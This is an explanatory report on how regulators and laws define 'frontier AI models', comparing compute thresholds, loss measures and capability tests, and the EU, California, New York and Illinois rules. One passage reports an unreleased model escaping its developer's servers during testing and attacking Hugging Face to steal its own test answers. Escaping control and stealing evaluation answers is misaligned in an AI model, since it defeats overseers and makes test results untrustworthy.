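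These trades work only within limits, and they make each answer far more expensive. A company serving millions of customers could hardly afford a thousandfold increase in the cost of each answer, but an attacker who needs one working exploit might.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take this computation into account as well. But the developer cannot know before training how much computing power users will later use on a question, and with an open-weight model it may never find out. A threshold that included this computation would be a better guide to ability, but the developer could no longer calculate in advance whether a model would exceed it.

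### Whether the recent fall in pretraining loss shows higher efficiency

OpenAI has released pretraining loss data that might seem to show how much more ability developers now get from each FLOP. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to the fourth. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token in the test text, and average the results. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69.

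OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

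The chart plots loss against release date, so it does not show that ability per FLOP has risen sevenfold, or by any particular amount. A faster fall could come from more efficient training, much larger training runs or both. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Larger runs could explain more of the change than one might expect. Over a short range, loss falls by a roughly constant amount each time a developer multiplies compute by a given factor. If efficiency stayed the same, the developer would have to raise the yearly growth factor of its compute to the seventh power to make loss fall seven times as fast. If pretraining compute had been growing 4.6-fold a year, it would now have to grow more than 40,000-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, about sixfold growth would be enough.

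The slower starting point is plausible for OpenAI, since it had been focusing on later stages of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. Part of the acceleration may therefore be a return to larger pretraining runs. The test may also exaggerate the trend, because it uses a small sample of code and newer models may have trained on more code. This is less of a concern because Ivanov found that using code instead of ordinary web text made little difference for open-weight models.

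The loss figures matter more as a possible replacement for compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI published the data, proposes loss as a measure companies could use to compare models and set shared safety standards. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone for this purpose, because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of recent progress. Learning more from each FLOP lowers a model's loss but doesn't change its FLOP count.

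But loss, like compute, poorly captures the effects of later training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. By this measure, GPT-4o and o3 would have been about equal. Loss can also be manipulated. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

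### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but reply that a threshold should only decide which models regulators look at first. Kumar and Manning cite *Training Compute Thresholds*, where Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is a good initial filter for general-purpose models that might be risky, and that closer examination then determines what each developer has to do.

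Using compute only as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. Epoch AI believes that the video generators Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2 and Veo 3, from Google, probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. These are specialised models that don't need to be tested for the ability to write computer viruses. Including them adds little work if crossing the threshold leads only to a short review, but if it leads straight to the full set of obligations, compute alone determines how they are regulated. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest that governments could lighten the requirements for less risky models as more models exceed the threshold.

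The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter gives nobody a reason to examine them. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a system like the one that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules would almost certainly go unnoticed, as would the distilled model. A regulator needs another way to cover such models, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its training compute.

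Regulators could also set the filter lower, as long as the first review takes little effort. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would include the distilled model. In Kumar and Manning's data, 19 models had passed that level by the end of 2023, compared with the four above 10^25. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025, and fewer than half of them were notable enough for its main dataset.

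## Why no single criterion has been agreed

A legal definition has to sort models in a way that developers, regulators and courts can all apply. Anderljung and colleagues list the requirements in an appendix to their 2023 paper. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering models that the law has no reason to regulate, or under-inclusive, missing models that the law exists to control. It should be precise enough to settle whether a given model counts, and clear to non-experts. It should also be practicable, so that checking a model takes little effort, and flexible enough to cope with technical progress.

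For frontier models, the appendix adds that developers should be able to tell before training whether the rules will cover a planned model, because some of the rules may govern the training itself. It suggests looking at the data, algorithms and compute that will go into a model instead of waiting for the finished model's test results.

### The four notions compared

Whether a definition covers too much or too little depends on the purpose of the law that uses it. The judgments below are for a law meant to prevent severe harm to the public.

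| Desirable feature | Relative performance | Best at a task | Possible danger | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Partly. It includes advanced models that pose little risk. | No. Most fields have a best model, and most of those are harmless. | Partly. Almost any capable model "could" be dangerous. | Partly. It includes some video generators. |
| Not under-inclusive | No. A dangerous model drops out once rivals overtake it. | No. It misses the second-best model for designing toxins. | Mostly. It deliberately leaves out specialised models. | No. It misses distilled models and small biological ones. |
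| Precise | Partly. It needs a stated lag and an agreed benchmark. | No. Anyone can split a task into smaller ones. | No. Nobody has settled how dangerous is dangerous enough. | Yes, once the law says which operations count. |
| Understandable | Yes. "Close to the best" is a familiar idea. | Yes. So is "best in its field". | Partly. The idea is familiar, but judging a weapons risk takes expertise. | Yes. Anyone can compare two numbers. |
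| Practicable | Partly. Someone has to test rival models too. | No. Every task needs its own ranking. | No. Uncertain cases need a risk assessment. | Yes for developers, who know their own totals. |
| Flexible | Yes. It moves with the best models. | Yes. Each new record resets it. | Yes. It follows the harm, whatever technique produces it. | No. The number stays put while training methods improve. |
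| Decidable before training | No. It depends on future scores, including rivals' scores. | No. Nobody knows which model will hold the record. | No. It depends on abilities that nobody has seen yet. | Yes. Developers plan the total in advance. |

Compute does well on the most measures, but that alone doesn't make it the best criterion, because a rule can be precise and easy to apply and still cover the wrong models. The danger-based criterion is best at covering the right models but is among the hardest to administer.

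Improving a definition in one respect can make it worse in another. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making a compute threshold more flexible with a formula that lowers it as training becomes more efficient, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year, in line with one estimate of efficiency gains, would be about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 1.4 × 10^23 after six. The six-year figure is close to a level that hundreds of models had already passed by mid-2025.

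The formula would keep roughly the same ability requirement over time, which makes sense if a certain level of ability is dangerous at any date. But it would bring in many of the small and academic developers that Anderljung and colleagues wanted to exempt. A developer planning a training run two years ahead would also no longer know what threshold would apply.

Anderljung and colleagues found none of the options in the appendix "fully satisfying", but they were optimistic that someone could write a precise enough definition.

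### Why every current definition gives something up

The verdicts in the table suggest that any definition available now gives up either some accuracy or some advance warning. Danger is the reason for singling out frontier models, but nobody can measure a model's danger before training it. The properties developers can measure beforehand, mainly compute, are only loosely related to danger, and the relationship weakens as training methods change.

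Danger is what matters for laws against catastrophic harm, but there are other reasons to start with the leading models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only a few firms build them, so governments can follow developments without a large increase in staff and expertise. It also argues that society is likely to be least prepared for whatever appears at the frontier. On these grounds, a definition that covers only a few leading firms is useful even if some of their models are harmless.

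How dangerous a model is also depends on how it is used. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* holds that the boundary of the frontier shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. A model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous when it can run programs on a company's network, and its developer may not know before training which way it will be used.

### Whether better tests or forecasts could resolve the conflict

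In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to determine in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. Testing of finished models has improved since then, and developers can sometimes anticipate an ability during training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. But predicting one ability from another remains hard. For example, Kimi's coding score was a poor predictor of how well it could hack.

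Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not be enough to predict the harm it would do, which also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, what else they could use, and how well their targets could defend themselves. Anderljung and colleagues considered having regulators rate the size and probability of the harm a model would add, perhaps on a scale like the one in the British government's National Risk Register, but they expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

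When dangerous models are rare, even a good forecast could put many harmless models under the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that developers plan 200 models, 10 of which would be dangerous, and a forecast classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models but also flags 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the 28 flagged models are harmless.

Better tests would help more if every rule could wait for their results. Release rules can, because the developer has a finished model to test, but rules about training and internal use must apply earlier. An incident in July 2026 showed why such early rules may be needed. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) recounts that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way out of the company's secure servers during internal testing, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to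 its own cybersecurity test. A law that applied only after testing would have come too late. Test results are also worthless if the model has obtained the answers.

Lawmakers could use two definitions at different stages. Planned compute would trigger inexpensive duties before training, such as notifying a regulator and securing the servers, and test results would determine which models faced restrictions on release. This would ease the conflict considerably, but lawmakers would no longer have a single criterion.

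### Whether measurable proxies have to get worse

Compute is a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. One reason is that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, so raising the threshold could not fix the controls, and for several years they were, in the Institute for Law & AI's words, "ineffective at best". Training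 compute could also become obsolete as a measure if more of a model's ability comes from the computation it uses to answer each question.

Developers know the type of training data beforehand, as well as the amount of compute. Data type can be a better guide to a particular danger, which is why the 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Moonshot's removal of security material lowered Kimi's hacking score but left most of the ability in place. Data type is harder to quantify than compute, and a law based on it would need a different rule for each danger. The premise that measurable proxies track danger only loosely is therefore well supported for compute alone, but less so for all the inputs together.

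A developer also can't know what other people will add to its model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company could openly release a model just below a compute threshold and someone else could then train it past the threshold. They suggest minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, these requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP, so there would be two thresholds instead of one.

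The argument holds for a single definition that has to work before training. It explains why every definition has faults, but not why people have failed to agree on one, since they often agree on faulty definitions. Most countries let people vote at 18, for example, although age is a crude measure of political judgement. The lack of agreement on frontier models also has other causes, which would remain even with a perfect test for danger.

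### Different purposes

Writers often need only a definition precise enough for their purpose. Schuett, writing about corporate audits, defines "AI" as whatever people generally consider to be AI, and notes that this would not work in regulation. For "frontier AI", he adopts the wording of the Seoul commitments and puts three rival definitions in footnotes. His argument for internal audit would change little if he had chosen one of the others, since they would cover much the same companies.

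*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* can define its scope broadly because it is a survey of risks. It covers models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains", along with agents, groups of agents and robots built on such models. It rejects fixed thresholds for parameters or compute, and it excludes military uses because of its research focus. This scope is clear enough for readers of a survey, but a company could not use it to work out its legal duties.

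The choice of term can also depend on the audience. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post for people who discuss extreme risks with non-specialists, recommends choosing a term that fits the systems in question without putting listeners off. It describes "frontier AI" as useful for the most advanced models, but cautions that the term is associated with industry and that Anderljung and colleagues use it to mean something else.

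Organizations define frontier AI for different purposes, which call for different boundaries. For example, a trade body that wants more members benefits from a broad definition, while an agency with twenty inspectors needs a narrow one.

### Who gains from where the line falls

A company just above a legal threshold has compliance costs that a rival just below it avoids. The largest companies might still welcome strict rules, because a licensing system could concentrate power in their hands. Anderljung and colleagues also see a risk that regulators' need for the leading companies' expertise will lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the industry they govern. They recommend institutions that can limit private influence, and detailed input from academia and civil society before governments act on their proposals.

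Outside pressure affected the definition in California's SB 1047. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 still had the performance test, which would have covered efficiently trained models below the compute threshold. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators amended it repeatedly, and the final version had the $100 million cost requirement instead of the test.

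At 2024 prices, the cost requirement excluded nothing, because any training run above 10^26 operations would have cost more than the required minimum. But it would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper. The change therefore replaced a test that guarded against the law covering too little with one that guarded against it covering too much. Both versions were technically defensible, so technical considerations alone cannot explain the change.

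Governments also have their own interests, and a country that regulates more models than its neighbours may fear that companies will leave. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, since customers are unlikely to move abroad to use a different one. Sexton wants American policy to cover the most worrying capabilities without slowing frontier development or losing the country's lead over China. This position is partly about where to draw the line, and people with other priorities would draw it elsewhere. Similar reasons have led to a political dispute over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

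Campaigners against workplace surveillance have little to gain from any of these criteria, because the software that tracks warehouse workers is unlikely to count as a frontier model under any of them. Some of the hostility to the term comes from people in this position.

A definition isn't wrong just because an organisation benefits from it. It is also hard to show that such an interest shaped a particular wording, except where drafts changed in public, as in California, or where an organisation gave its reasons, as the Frontier Model Forum did for its broad membership rule.

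### Objections to the word

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. According to Ravindran and colleagues' summary, the term is hype about something hypothetical and moves attention from the actual harms of AI to imagined doomsday scenarios.

Others have made similar complaints about the wider debate. An article in Scientific American accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts governments setting up frontier-AI taskforces with Amazon warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm, and calls the laws that protect these workers increasingly inadequate.

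The objection that the danger was hypothetical was fair in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought no deployed model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker now that Claude Mythos Preview has found serious flaws in widely used software and OpenAI's unreleased model has attacked a real company.

*Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar, also defends thinking about harms before they occur. It recommends limiting speculation to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. This limit answers the objection that all forecasts about AI are guesswork, but it excludes the most extreme scenarios, which critics complain about most.

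The distraction argument succeeds only if discussing future catastrophes reduces attention to present harms, and if the lost attention would probably have led to better policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) questions each causal step. People who discuss one AI risk might instead become more interested in the others. The argument also has supporters inside the industry, including former Meta executive Nick Clegg, so it doesn't simply divide critics from companies.

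Some legislation suggests that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people and also sets rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent, whatever model produced them. Concern about frontier AI has therefore not stopped governments from acting on present harms, though they might have given those harms more attention without it. The objection remains plausible for events with a limited agenda, such as the Bletchley summit.

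In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously, but they think people who describe AI as either a saviour or an existential threat avoid the question of who is responsible for it. A frontier definition can help answer that question if it assigns duties to a named developer.

The frontier metaphor also has critics. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, argues that frontiers have given Americans a "permission structure" for exploitation. It compares AI companies that train on copyrighted material to Californian gold miners who trespassed on public land and were still allowed to claim the minerals they found. It also mentions Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour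 processing data for OpenAI, some of it extremely violent.

The historical comparison doesn't show that the word "frontier" contributed to companies' use of free data and cheap labour. They had commercial reasons to use both, whatever they called their models.

Wakefield says that "frontier" once suggested an open edge to explore but now suggests a dangerous threshold, and that this change suits both AI laboratories and safety organisations. She thinks the word encourages panic, whereas Schneier and Sanders think it encourages recklessness. It may do both, for different audiences, but it is hard to object to the word on both grounds at once.

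*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) is about AI vocabulary in general, including "hallucination" and "bias". It argues that misleading language can be "systematically advantageous to powerful actors" while the risks fall on vulnerable people. The ambiguity of "frontier" could work this way if, for example, a company advertised its models as "frontier" for prestige but used a narrow definition with regulators.

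Jernite (2026), in *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, objects to the idea of a single frontier because it implies that bigger models are better and that a few companies should lead. Jernite lists other frontiers, including training efficiency, transparency, small size and speed. In a paper from India, Ravindran and colleagues similarly suggest that the frontier could be the smallest model that does a given job. Both have a stake in the question, since Jernite works at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, and the Indian paper argues for smaller systems. But they are right that a single ranking leaves out other kinds of progress. Progress in making models smaller also matters for safety, because a dangerous ability spreads further once models that run on cheap hardware have it.

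Abandoning the term "frontier" would not settle which models should count. European law refers instead to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the 2023 American executive order referred to "dual-use foundation models". Both still used a compute threshold, and both thresholds have the faults that people find in definitions of frontier models.

### Whether anyone needs a common definition

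Sexton argues that the most pressing question is how to design a good policy, not which definition of a frontier model is technically correct. On this view, each law can define its own target. A law on cyberattacks could set a test of hacking ability, one on biological weapons could cover models trained on biological data, and an export rule could be based on the number of chips.

Consumer Federation of America (2025) applies similar reasoning to the broader term "AI", arguing that the technologies sold under that name have distinct abilities, uses and harms, and that grouping them together is a marketing ploy. Separate definitions would also cover products that fall outside every frontier definition. Sexton gives the example of agentic systems such as OpenAI Codex, which use a model to operate other software and will need their own rules.

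This approach removes much of the conflict. A definition with one purpose has to include only the models relevant to that purpose, and lawmakers can choose which faults to accept. For example, lawmakers who use a test of hacking ability need not decide whether a weather model counts.

The main problem with having no agreed criterion is that findings about "frontier models" are hard to compare. Sexton listed seven such models in May 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year was 24 models above 10^26 FLOP and 77 above 10^25. A claim that half of all frontier models had passed a safety test could therefore mean about 4, 12 or 38 models. If one country reported more incidents than another, the difference might come from how each defines the term. Researchers would also have trouble telling whether a law had made models safer or had merely covered a safer group of models.

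Companies that operate in several places would also have the extra work of applying each definition to every model. Sexton is not very concerned about which definition is technically correct, but still wants a single national standard in the United States and warns that a patchwork of state rules could leave some safety risks unaddressed. International pledges are even more exposed to this problem, since each signatory could adopt an interpretation that excludes its own models.

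If developers disclosed each model's training compute, release date, benchmark scores and results on tests for dangerous abilities, researchers could apply any of the definitions to the same set of models. This would restore much of the lost comparability without an agreed definition. However, detailed results on dangerous abilities could help attackers, and developers often treat compute figures as trade secrets. A regulator could collect those figures in confidence and publish only how many models met each definition.

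## How laws define the category

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that single out the most advanced general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the states as California, New York and Illinois.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Which models it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in application since August 2025 | Models as capable as the most advanced ones, which the law presumes of any model above 10^25 FLOP, and models that the European Commission designates |
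| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | The same as California |

The European law treats exceeding the compute threshold as evidence about a model's abilities, and a company can dispute what that evidence shows. The threshold is the main part of the definition in the state laws, so a company whose model exceeds it can dispute little except how the compute was calculated.

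### American definitions from 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways, both quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. One was a danger test, which required a model to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

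The other definition was a numerical placeholder: the temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Only the order's placeholder compute threshold determined which developers had to report to the government. A developer would have had to report a harmless language model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but not one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that met the order's danger test because it could have helped an amateur make a nerve agent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

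California's SB 1047 never became law, but its definition changed considerably between drafts while the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either that threshold or a performance test, which compared it with a model trained above the threshold in 2024. Nobody could make that comparison at the time, because no model in Epoch AI's data passed the threshold until 2025.

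In the final version, a model had to meet both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost requirement to be covered. The developer would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not have avoided coverage by using unusually cheap chips. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

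### Joining tests with "or" and with "and"

When a definition adds a second test with "or", the category can only grow, because a model needs to pass just one of the two, whereas a test added with "and" can only shrink the category, because a model must then pass both.

The table applies both versions of SB 1047 to four models, assuming that computing has become cheaper and 10^26 operations cost $50 million. It leaves out the rule on fine-tuning.

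| Model | Operations | Cost | As good as a 10^26 model from 2024 | Compute test alone | May 2024 version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 × 10^26 | $150 million | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| F | 1.2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Yes | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| G | 4 × 10^25 | $20 million | Yes | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| H | 10^25 | $5 million | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

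The compute test alone covers E and F. The May version adds G, an efficiently trained model, and the final version drops F, which cost less than $100 million to train. At this price, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations of computing, so the final version's two tests amount to a single threshold at that level. If the price halved again, the effective threshold would double without a vote in the legislature.

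An "and" rule is also easier for a developer to avoid, because its model only has to stay below one of the thresholds. Under an "or" rule, the model has to stay below all of them, including any that are hard to predict. G's developer could have known how much compute G used and still not known whether the May version covered it.

According to Maldonado, New York's original RAISE Act had a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and also covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions. Without the cost floor, the category can include more models, but it no longer includes those that qualified only through distillation. At current prices, removing the distillation clause probably matters more, since few training runs above 10^26 operations are likely to cost much less than $100 million, whereas distillation is common.

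### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Because a frontier model must meet all these conditions as well as the compute threshold, the definition excludes a weather model however much compute its training uses, but leaves some doubt about broad biological models.

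The definition does not test how dangerous a model is or how it ranks against other models. The act addresses danger through the duties it imposes. Large developers must explain how they assess "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

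This arrangement avoids the circularity that troubled Anderljung and colleagues, because a developer can tell whether the act applies without first assessing the danger. However, the act does not cover a model below the threshold, even if everyone agrees that it is dangerous. The legislature knowingly accepted this drawback, stating in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

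SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control with it. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only the large ones must publish and follow a safety framework.

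The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. An employee of a smaller frontier developer can sue over retaliation, but the state attorney general cannot use these penalties to make the company publish its report. The revenue test therefore exempts smaller companies from most of the enforcement as well as the strictest duties.

Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can afford safety work. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet stays in the lower tier, even if its model is the best in the world. The rule on common control stops a large company from avoiding the higher tier by training its models through a small subsidiary.

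New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) limits the law to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. The geographical limit excludes very little. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that all three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

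Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it was the first state law to require independent safety audits. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state-level model emerging, because the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states.

The wording still differs slightly between states. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has started a training run and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, refers to somebody who "initiates the training of" a frontier model but does not mention intentions. A company halfway through a large run might therefore argue that it had not yet trained, or begun to train, a model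 of the required size. The argument is weak, because it would leave the word "initiates" with almost no effect, but the Californian wording rules it out.

New York and Illinois also set a fine of $1,000 a day for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement. Neither text defines that phrase, but both define a "large frontier developer" by its revenue, and the fine presumably applies to that developer's models.

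### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This description follows the Commission's copy of the article, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* quotes the definition of high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This definition is relative and very close to the ones that governments and companies adopted at Bletchley and Seoul. The European Commission has explained that systemic risks come from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent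 impact.

A purely relative test would be hard to enforce, so the act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can include arguments that the model should not count, which according to Maldonado requires showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

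The presumption spares the Commission from testing every large model. It puts the work on the developer, who has the best access to the model and the strongest reason to produce evidence. But the threshold no longer fits the definition. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and they cannot all match the most advanced models on any ordinary reading of those words. A recital to the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk, but 10^25 FLOP is now a weak predictor of which models are the most advanced.

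Many developers should be able to rebut the presumption if the Commission takes the definition literally. If it reads "most advanced" loosely, the category will cover dozens of models and the relative test will have little effect. Developers of older models have the clearest case for an exemption, but a successful rebuttal does not show that a model is safe.

The Commission can also add models below the threshold by designating them. Annex XIII of the act lists seven criteria for this, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users doesn't measure ability, so a moderately capable model could qualify because hundreds of millions of people rely on it, which no American definition allows for.

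The European rule covers a general-purpose model if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and its developer has not successfully rebutted its inclusion, if it has proven high-impact capabilities, or if officials designate it. The second and third routes cover efficiently trained models, as California's May 2024 draft would have done, and the rebuttal lets out large models of modest ability. The rule is therefore better than the American ones at covering the right models, but it is less predictable because two of its three routes depend on officials' judgement.

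The act also has a lower threshold for general-purpose models that do not pose systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as complying with copyright law. A large video generator could therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe, while its status in California would depend on whether making videos counts as "generality of output".

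### What each law counts as training compute

The European presumption depends on the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission (2025) explains how to count it in an annex to its guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer has to include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training.

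Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that when a model is distilled or quantised from a larger one, the guidelines also count the compute used to train the original. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. The article describes this rule for the lower threshold, which is used to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The higher threshold also uses cumulative training compute, so the same rule presumably applies.

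The three state laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore cannot stay below 10^26 by leaving out fine-tuning. This settles, for these laws, the doubt that Pistillo and Villalobos raised about the 2023 executive order.

The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate it is not part of any training run and exclude it. The state laws do count integer operations, whereas the European threshold refers only to floating-point ones. If developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic, which some chips perform more efficiently, that compute would not count toward the European threshold unless the Commission interpreted "floating-point operations" broadly.

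The laws are harder to apply when two companies split the training. Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and another uses a further 6 × 10^25 to improve it. The improved model has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model under California and New York law. But both states define a frontier developer as somebody who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and each company has used only 6 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for the model.

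Under an alternative reading, the first company's compute would count towards the second company's total. That would close the gap, but it would also make a student who lightly fine-tuned a very large open-weight model a frontier developer. The California legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a court would probably prefer the natural reading.

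SB 1047's separate rule on fine-tuning would have covered the second company only if the original model had been above the threshold. The European guidelines handle the case better. As a rule of thumb, they make a company responsible for a modified model if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Here the changes take as much compute as the original training, so the second company would be responsible, and the total compute is far above 10^25.

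### Federal proposals and other countries

The first of two federal proposals in 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 4 June they published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill based on part of the draft. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees.

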